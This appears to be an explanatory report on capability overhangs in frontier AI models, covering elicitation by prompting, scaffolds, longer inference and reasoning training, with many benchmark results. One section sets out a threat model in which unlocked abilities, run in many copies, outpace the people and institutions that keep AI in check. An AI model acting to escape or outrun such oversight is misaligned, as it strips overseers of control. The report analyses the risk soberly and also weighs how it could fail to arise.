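# Capability overhang in frontier AI models: latent abilities, sudden gains in reasoning and agency, and strategic advantage

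## What is a capability overhang?

A capability overhang exists when an AI model could do more than its users or testers have so far got it to do. The overhang is the gap between the model's present performance and what the same model could achieve with methods that people already know or will soon find, such as a better prompt, better tools, more computing time per answer or a little extra training. Researchers and policymakers care about it because they judge a model's usefulness and danger largely from tests, which measure only what the testers managed to get out of the model.

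A case from July 2026 shows the effect on a small scale. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a fixed set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games using the benchmark's official software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's staff reviewed the model's attempts and traced much of the failure to that software. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it deleted the oldest moves too. The staff kept the reasoning, replaced the deleted moves with summaries of earlier play and ran the games again. The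 score rose to 38.3%, against an estimated 48% for the average human tester, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The staff had not changed the model's weights, the numbers set during training that hold whatever it has learned.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, later found the same pattern. In September 2026, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 98.6% with software that preserves its reasoning, at the same effort setting. ARC Prize will keep reporting both figures because it believes a truly general system should cope with the minimal set-up. That position is fair, and it bears on the definition of an overhang, because a model has an ability only under particular conditions. Claiming that a model has an overhang means predicting that it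 would do more under better conditions.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model, meaning one near the limit of what the field can do, goes through two rounds of training and then runs inside other software, and its abilities can go unused at every step.

In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights to predict what comes next. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal, because predicting the next line of a proof takes some grasp of proofs. But it only continues text, so if it is given an exam question, it may well produce five more exam questions. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes the unused ability in terms of the region around a pretrained model's weights, which it says is dense with slightly different settings that are each expert at some task. Its algorithm searches for these settings by random guessing and checking.

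Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of the behaviour they want, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. If an automatic check decides the reward, for example by running a program's tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Some post-training costs very little. In his newsletter *Import AI 321*, Jack Clark (2023) described how Stanford researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA into an assistant called Alpaca, spending about $500 on demonstrations written by an OpenAI model and $100 on the fine-tuning. In blind comparisons with the OpenAI model, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. A hundred dollars of training can hardly have taught a model English or history, so most of the knowledge must already have been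 in LLaMA. It is harder to tell how much of Alpaca's similarity to the OpenAI model was skill and how much was copied style, and Clark wrote only that the performance "superficially seems close".

Inference is the running of a finished model. The weights are fixed, but the operator still decides how many tokens (word fragments) the model may use on a problem, how many attempts it gets and how to check them. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a method applied at this stage. One of the models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per query, and it almost always ran out on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Huang and Yang therefore split the work into steps. The model drafts a proof and reviews it with a fresh token allowance. A second prompt then has it list errors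 and gaps as a strict grader would, and a third step repairs them. The loop repeats until a proof passes the check five times. With this method, each of three leading models solved five of the six problems of 2025 (about 83%), whereas they had scored between 21% and 38% when the best of 32 attempts was chosen. Huang and Yang concluded that the models already had the mathematical ability, and they wrote of "latent capabilities". A latent capability here means an ability that a model does not show in ordinary use but does show with better prompting, tools, sampling or light training. Methods that bring out such abilities are called elicitation.

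The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, surrounds the running model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) includes in the harness the standing instructions, the tools the model can call, the way tool output is returned to the model, and the trimming of overlong conversations. The ARC-AGI-3 case is an example of a scaffold's effect. Scaffolds can also hide an ability that the bare model displays. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was right 44% of the time on a search for equivalent programs when it received the task directly, but never inside one of the harnesses.

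Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, hold a model $M$ and its evaluator fixed and vary only the harness $h$, so that they can attribute changes in the results to $h$. Writing $S(M,h)$ for the score, one can extend their notation to the overhang itself:

$$O(M) = \max_{h \in H} S(M,h) - S(M,h_0)$$

Here $h_0$ is the set-up in present use and $H$ is the collection of set-ups that people know or will soon find, including prompts, sampling methods and light training. Nobody can compute the maximum. A successful elicitation shows that the overhang was at least that large, but a failed one shows little, because the next method might work. $H$ is restricted to light training because, with unlimited training, even an untrained network would have an overhang as large as the best model's abilities, and the term would be meaningless. Where light training ends is a matter of judgement,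 and the dispute over whether reasoning training uncovers abilities or creates them is partly about where to draw that line.

### Capability, compute and deployment

Writers on AI also use "overhang" for two other gaps. A compute overhang is a stock of computing hardware large enough that a new method or model could immediately run at large scale. Even a model with no hidden abilities could exploit this unused hardware. A deployment overhang is the gap between what people could already do with AI and what they use it for. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, reports executives' accounts of teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, inside companies that don't know how to organise around them. These anecdotes probably overstate the gains, but they illustrate the gap between what small teams already do with AI and what the rest of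 their companies do with it.

The gaps can open and close independently. Better elicitation closes a capability overhang, and adoption closes a deployment overhang even if nobody discovers anything new about the model. A laboratory might also find a surprising new ability in a model but have only enough chips to run a few copies.

Questions about reasoning depend on the capability overhang because they concern one model and the methods applied to it. They include whether long written reasoning draws on abilities that the base model already had, and whether those abilities were unlocked suddenly. Strategic advantage also depends on the compute overhang, because elicitation alone yields a single, more capable system, and running enough copies of it to form a workforce takes a large stock of hardware. The deployment overhang plays a secondary role, since an actor that used AI fully would start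 ahead of institutions that use little of the AI available to them.

### How the term changed its meaning

The oldest of the three senses concerns hardware. In a 2012 chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon imagined that computing power kept getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence stayed out of reach. When someone finally wrote the software, there would be a "computing overhang", enough cheap hardware to run a great many copies at once. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) called this "hardware overhang" and described it as one of the conditions that could make the transition from human-level to far greater machine intelligence fast. Both works assumed that the software would arrive late and more or less complete.

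In July 2020, after OpenAI presented its large language model GPT-3, the machine learning researcher Andy Jones published *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, which started from a forum comment about hardware overhang and widened the term. Jones used "overhang" to mean that people had long been able to build transformative AI but had not done so because nobody realised it was possible. The unused resource was now the capacity to train a much bigger model. Jones expected GPT-3 to set off projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, on timelines of months. Larger models did follow, but more slowly than Jones expected. GPT-4 came out more than two and a half years later.

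In March 2023, Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of a "capability overhang" in GPT-4. Clark argued that the model could do so many more kinds of things than its predecessors that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the extent of its abilities at release. Clark expected people to discover those abilities collectively over the following years, and until then nobody would know the full range of possible misuse. The term now referred to undiscovered abilities in a finished model.

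By 2026 the phrase had become business vocabulary, and its meaning had loosened again. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, defines the capability overhang as the gap between what models can do and "what almost anyone is doing with them". Strictly, that is a deployment overhang, but one of his examples is about discovery. He did not know that GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, until it did so unprompted while making a trailer for his book. *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement*, a newsletter by a Wall Street Journal columnist, mixes the two senses within a few lines. Its heading is about undiscovered abilities, and its first sentence is about people who make little use of AI. *Frontier Overhangs*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026), argues that models improve faster than customers can absorb them, so slower progress would shrink the overhang and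 benefit the leading laboratories. The older worry was that a pause would enlarge the overhang, because unused hardware would accumulate. Both can be true because they refer to different gaps.

### Reasoning, agency and two ways to measure them

A reasoning model is a model trained to work through a problem in a long written chain of steps before it answers. For example, if someone asks which weekday falls 100 days after a Tuesday, a model without this training tends to name a day immediately, while a reasoning model first writes that 100 days is 14 weeks and 2 days, and then answers Thursday.

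An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. Agency is the degree to which it can do this unaided. For example, an agent told that a shop's checkout page is broken opens the code, reproduces the fault, reads the error message, edits a file and runs the tests. If the tests fail, it tries something else. It can't do any of this without a scaffold, which gives it access to the files and lets it run the tests.

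The evaluation organisation METR measures progress in agency by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* breaks the calculation into three steps. Researchers record how long human experts take over each task, estimate how the model's chance of success falls as that time grows, and read off the length at which the chance is 50%. METR fits an S-shaped curve,

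$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ the time horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the fall. Take $h$ as one hour and, for illustration, $\beta$ as 1. The model then succeeds at 88% of fifteen-minute tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks, and its horizon at 80% reliability is only about 23 minutes. The hour refers to human effort; the model itself may finish in five minutes or take all night. Long tasks are the weak part of the data. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, but it had timed people on only five of those 31.

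The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so that models from different years can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. GPT-5.5 Pro scores less than a point below Claude Fable 5, but each score has an uncertainty of about three points either way, so the index cannot rank those two.

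Both measures reflect how a model performs with the scaffold and settings used in testing, so they leave out any remaining overhang. A jump in either measure may come from new ability or better elicitation of existing ability.

### From latent ability to advantage

The safety concern about overhangs is that a change in method, perhaps a modest one, could unlock abilities that nobody has seen in a model. Because the hardware already exists, the improved system could soon run quickly and in many copies. Those copies could then outplan or outpace the people and institutions that would otherwise keep them in check.

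Each step depends on the ones before it, so someone who gave each a 70% chance, given the earlier ones, would give the whole chain about 24%. Each step also needs its own evidence. The ARC-AGI-3 and Olympiad results support the first two steps, but only for puzzle games and competition mathematics, where success is easy to check. They provide no evidence about whether a thousand copies accomplish much more than ten.

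Any step from latent ability to strategic advantage could fail. Developers who search hard for better methods may already have drawn out most of their models' abilities, leaving little to release. If much remains, it may emerge through small improvements over years, giving testers and institutions time to adjust. Copies may be too expensive to run in large numbers, or they may repeat one another's mistakes. A large, fast workforce of AI systems may still have to wait for experiments, factories and human consent, or face rivals with similar models. Even if an advantage resulted, it could fall well short of what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition.

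## What has improved models after they were trained?

The argument that latent abilities can lead to strategic advantage starts from the claim that people can get much more out of a finished model by changing how they use it. Researchers have tested this claim for years by rewording prompts, giving models tools, sampling many answers and picking one, fine-tuning on small datasets, rebuilding scaffolds and allowing longer runs. Each method has produced a large gain in at least one case but stopped helping at some point.

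### Prompting

The best-known early result came from adding one sentence to the prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after each question they gave text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems.

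The sentence made the model write out intermediate results before it gave an answer. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, and the text it has already written becomes input for the next one. Writing out the steps therefore gives it more computation and somewhere to keep partial results. Solved examples in the prompt helped far less if they lacked the steps. Accuracy on MultiArith was 33.8% with eight examples that gave only the answers and 93.0% with eight that included written reasoning.

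The sentence did little or nothing for problems with only one step. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on AddSub, a set of simple sums in words, and from 68.8% to 64.6% on a commonsense quiz. At least one apparent gain came from the format of the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with the sentence, but the model scored 54.3% without any written reasoning when Kojima and colleagues ended the prompt with a plain "The answer is". The MultiArith gain was almost unchanged under the same check.

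Once a prompt gets a model to write out its steps, rewording it further helps only a little. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes a program that writes and tests prompts. The best replacement it found for "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy from 78.7% to 82.0% on MultiArith and from 40.7% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Developers now train reasoning models to write out their steps without being prompted.

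### Gains measured in training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a general-knowledge quiz may be very different achievements. To put such gains on one scale, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much extra training compute would have bought the same improvement. They sorted the methods into five types:

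- tool enhancements, which teach a model to use something like a calculator or a browser;
- prompting enhancements, which change the input text;
- scaffolding enhancements, which run the model inside a program that passes information between its steps or copies;
- solution-choice enhancements, which generate several answers and select one;
- data enhancements, which produce better material for fine-tuning.

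Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ scores $p$, and the same model with an enhancement scores $p^*$. Let $C'$ be the compute needed to train a model that reaches $p^*$ without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is then

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A value of 5 means that the enhancement helped on that test as much as five times the training compute would have.

The survey includes a 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues with GPT-3 models on GSM8K. They had a model attempt each of 7,500 training problems 100 times, then fine-tuned it into a second model, called a verifier, that predicts which attempts are correct. For each new problem, the original model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it rated highest. With a verifier, a GPT-3 model of about 6 billion parameters beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. Both had been pretrained on the same amount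 of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at 26. Because the smaller model did better, the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but writing and rating 100 solutions meant that each answer took about 200 times as much compute.

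Often no such pair of models exists, so the survey interpolates. In a later experiment with verifiers, using about 200 times as much training compute raised a mathematics score by 20 points, and a better way of training the verifier raised it by 8. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the better verifier gave the same gain as $200^{8/20} \approx 8$ times the training compute.

Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training compute would improve a model as much as each method did. Where they could make an estimate, it was more than 5 times as much for most methods and more than 20 times for some. Fine-tuning, where a method needed it, typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining.

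Those multiples are less reliable than they look, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They relied on published results, often from researchers promoting a new method with tests that suited it. Their estimate for step-by-step reasoning, more than 9 on several benchmarks, comes from comparing Google's PaLM models. The largest of these was trained on too little text for its size, so the extra size helped less than it should have and the prompt looked more effective by comparison. Newer models gave smaller estimates. A huge multiple can also mean that more training barely helps on a particular test. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting (submitting the most common of many answers), the estimate was 1.2 million on a set of competition problems, and Davidson and colleagues call some of their estimates implausibly high. Multiplying the gains from several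 methods would probably overstate their combined effect, since they suspect that methods overlap when used on the same task. The survey is decent evidence that cheap methods can match a several-fold increase in training compute on particular tests, but it provides little evidence about general ability.

### Tools and small datasets

A tool takes over a part of the task that the model does badly. Toolformer, one of the systems in the survey, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It writes the call in the middle of its text, receives the result and continues. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the pretraining compute, and Toolformer beat the full GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Its translation scores did not improve significantly, even though it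 could call a translation system. Smaller versions struggled to learn to use the tools at all, so a model still needs the judgement to call a tool at the right moment.

Small datasets work best when something checks their quality. In a 2022 experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, language models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a computer ran the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on those that worked. This took about 0.04% of the pretraining compute and improved the smallest model more than increasing its training compute 22-fold would have. In a related test, a small model solved 7.5% of puzzles before fine-tuning, 21.5% after fine-tuning on unchecked solutions from a larger model, and 38.2% after fine-tuning on checked ones.

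Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour without much changing most of its other test scores. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on about 13,000 demonstrations and on human ratings. People strongly preferred its answers to GPT-3's, but it showed little or no improvement on many standard language tests. Developers can also train a model to copy a stronger model's answers, as Stanford did with Alpaca, but this can't improve the best model because there is no stronger one to copy. To improve reasoning, developers of frontier models now rely on reinforcement learning instead.

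### The same weights in different scaffolds

The compute-equivalent gain doesn't work as a measure for many agents, because the model can't attempt the task without a scaffold. Later researchers have instead run the same weights in two or more scaffolds and compared the scores.

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data of a published paper. The agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark operators' own scaffold. In December 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it scored 78%. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, that run cost $87, against more than $150 in CORE-Agent. Corrections to the grading then raised the score to 95%, but only the earlier 36-point gain came from changing the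 scaffold.

The jump could have come from Opus 4.5, which was only days old, or from the change of scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports results for three other Anthropic models in both scaffolds, which helps to separate the two explanations.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
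| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, when both used the CORE-Agent scaffold, but 36 points higher when both used Claude Code. Opus 4.1 itself scored 9 points lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, so the large gain came from combining the new model with the new scaffold. The benchmark's operators guessed that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. Each score comes from a single run on 45 tasks, so the 9-point differences amount to four tasks and may well be noise.

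The main gap shrank on a better version of the test. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) corrected 15 faulty tasks, dealt with 20 that allowed shortcuts and added ten new ones. Opus 4.5 then scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, a difference within the margin of error. The reasoning settings also differed, so it is unclear how much of the original 36-point gap came from faulty tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still showed a large gap, well outside the margin of error, scoring 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

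Specialised coding agents don't always outperform general-purpose ones, however. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared them with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. Opus 4.5 did about as well in a bare loop, where the model acts, reads the result and acts again, as in Claude Code, which came out ahead in 50.7% of resamples of the results. GPT-5 in Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% of resamples. One reason may be that people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas METR's agents work alone.

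These results suggest that many of the largest scaffold gains come from removing a handicap. METR's simple loop didn't handicap the model, so a more elaborate product added little. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this explanation, because OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, which the benchmark's standard software deleted. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra at lower levels of reasoning effort. With the standard software, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward, the score dropped from 62.7% at maximum effort to 17.5% at low effort. With the software that preserves reasoning, it was between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, even with reasoning effort set to "none". Much of the extra reasoning under the standard software apparently made up for lost memory.

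Some scaffolds do add something new. The company Poetiq built one for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize, that has a model check and refine its answers. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that it raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%. The weights were the same, so the 23-point gain came from the scaffold. This setup cost $30 a puzzle, while Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on its own for $2.20, according to ARC Prize. Weeks later, Poetiq reached 75% with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) notes that Poetiq had also changed its prompt and code, and that the score was for the public puzzles. Because both the model and the scaffold had changed, the further rise can't be credited to either one alone.

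The most carefully planned comparison is Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that involve web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered predictions in advance, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 of the questions, three times each. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 6 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 28 for Claude Opus 4.7. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software bug; counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but among Anthropic's models on the harder questions, the strongest gained the most. The simplest scaffold had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the 28-point gap. Starace also switched reasoning off for every model, which probably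 gave a planning scaffold more room to help.

The differences are usually smaller on coding benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, switching scaffolds changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. For the harder SWE-bench Pro, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Opus 4.5 scores of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. A scaffold may also affect token use much more than success. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds and found that the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 points, while tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold.

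Many such comparisons are too small to trust individually. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 27-point difference between scaffolds on a customer-service test, but that is four tasks out of 15, and none of its comparisons between extreme scaffolds reached statistical significance. Anthropic found that, with the model and scaffold fixed, success rates rose as it gave the test environment more computing resources. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total. In that case, an evaluator who counted every task solved with any of several scaffolds would find more ability than any single score shows.

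### Longer runs and repeated attempts

A user can also let the model work for longer without changing the scaffold. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in one simple scaffold. Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens. The model could keep submitting new answers and could summarise old material when its context filled up. The table shows the average gain over results at the token limit evaluators usually set, or at the top of the usual range where limits vary.

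| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Tested limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

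The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual token limits were already high. HealthBench is harder to explain, since its usual limit is very low, yet allowing hundreds of times as many tokens made almost no difference. The model may have lacked the medical knowledge, or the automatic grader may have failed to score better answers higher. The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

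These scores credit a model if any of its submissions was correct, so they measure whether it can find the right answer, which is easier than choosing which answer to give. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. Most runs also ended well before using up their token budget. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench stopped because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer, so a larger budget would have changed little.

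Splitting the budget among separate attempts can produce different ideas. Researchers report the result as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget into ten shorter attempts, the success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It rose by only 3 to 6 points on the three benchmarks where the model uses tools, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

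Pass@k overstates a model's ability, as repeated submission does, because somebody still has to pick out the correct answer. Picking it out is easiest in fields such as programming, where a computer can test the candidates. The survey by Davidson and colleagues includes AlphaCode, which generates large numbers of programs and discards those that fail the example tests. A 300-million-parameter version with a million samples per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter version with a thousand, although the larger one had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

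Returns to longer runs have diminished less in cybersecurity than in most fields. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with the security company Irregular in which models could use up to 50 million tokens. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget passed 10 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate, so each gain of that size took twice as many tokens as the last. The runs were still cheap, averaging about $10 each. Software work may be different, since the time horizon of Opus 4.5 barely changed when METR quadrupled its budget in Claude Code to 32 million tokens.

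Newer models make better use of a large token budget. In AISI's cyber tests, models from before November 2025 gained less from extra tokens than later ones did. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. With the budget fixed at 10 million, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On this test, eighteen months of new models therefore brought a nearly sixfold improvement, far more than the gain from using ten times the tokens.

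## Does reasoning training uncover old abilities or create new ones?

Prompts, scaffolds and longer runs don't change a model's weights, so any ability they bring out was already there. Reasoning training does change the weights, so its gains are harder to interpret. If it mostly uncovers abilities that base models already had, those models had a large capability overhang before reasoning training, and today's base models may have one too. If it creates new abilities, its gains are ordinary progress and are little evidence about other models' latent abilities. Since 2025, researchers have studied the question mainly by giving base models and their reasoning-trained versions hundreds or thousands of attempts at the same problems.

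### How the training works

One well-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a base model with 671 billion parameters using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, without the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations first.

Each training step began with 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. A program then checked the answers, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did keeping to the required layout, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. The software next compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of all 16 answers to the same question, which gave the answer's advantage:

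$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Finally, it adjusted the weights to make tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in the other answers less likely. A cap on each update and a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model kept the changes gradual.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so the method reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rare. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

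DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps and tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its accuracy reached 86.7% when Guo and colleagues took the most common of several answers. The model also wrote longer and longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although its post-training included no demonstrations of this.

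However, the base model had probably already been trained on such reasoning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data contained much mathematics and code, and therefore many written-out chains of reasoning, and that some web pages contained answers by OpenAI's models. In their account, this exposure enabled the base model to generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then selected the good ones. They also write that the model developed advanced strategies "autonomously". The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is consistent with both descriptions.

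### More attempts for the base model

An accuracy of 15.6% on single attempts doesn't show how many of the problems the base model could solve at all. Pass@k with a large $k$ comes closer. Suppose a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on only 1% of attempts will usually solve it at least once in 256 attempts. The chance that all 256 fail is $0.99^{256} \approx 0.08$, so pass@256 is about 92%.

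A benchmark score averages this figure over many problems, and which of two models scores higher can depend on $k$. For example, one model might solve half the problems every time and the other half never, while a second has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, the first scores 50% and the second 10%. With 256 attempts, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores almost 100%.

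*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that real models do change places in this way. It compared open base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen family and one from the LLaMA family, with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams, and the number of attempts per problem, $k$, rose to between 128 and 1,024. The trained versions were well ahead on single attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

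Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it along the way on competition problems they had kept out of the training set.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model's accuracy on single attempts nearly tripled, but the share of problems it could solve at all fell by about 5 points. Similarly, on AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

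Lucky guesses probably explain little of the base models' late lead. They could in principle matter on AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999 and a program that drew numbers at random would hit 64% of them within 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 24 had at least one sound solution. So did 5 of the 6 AIME problems they could judge. The base models also took a late lead on the programming tests, which a guess has almost no chance of passing.

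Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes correct solutions easier to sample without adding new ones, and that the base model's range limits what the trained model can solve. The first conclusion is well supported for these models. The second is less certain because their most direct check, which measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, used only two AIME problems. The training runs were also much shorter than DeepSeek's, and they left open whether models trained for longer would eventually overtake the base model.

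### Longer training and help from a teacher

In 2025, a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA tested longer training with a method called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). The team started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, which leaves it fewer new approaches to learn from, so ProRL included several measures to keep the answers varied. It also periodically updated the reference model, so that the penalty for drifting from it did not permanently tie the model to its starting point. The team reported that longer training could expand the range of problems a model can solve. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the gains then diminished after thousands of steps and performance sometimes fell.

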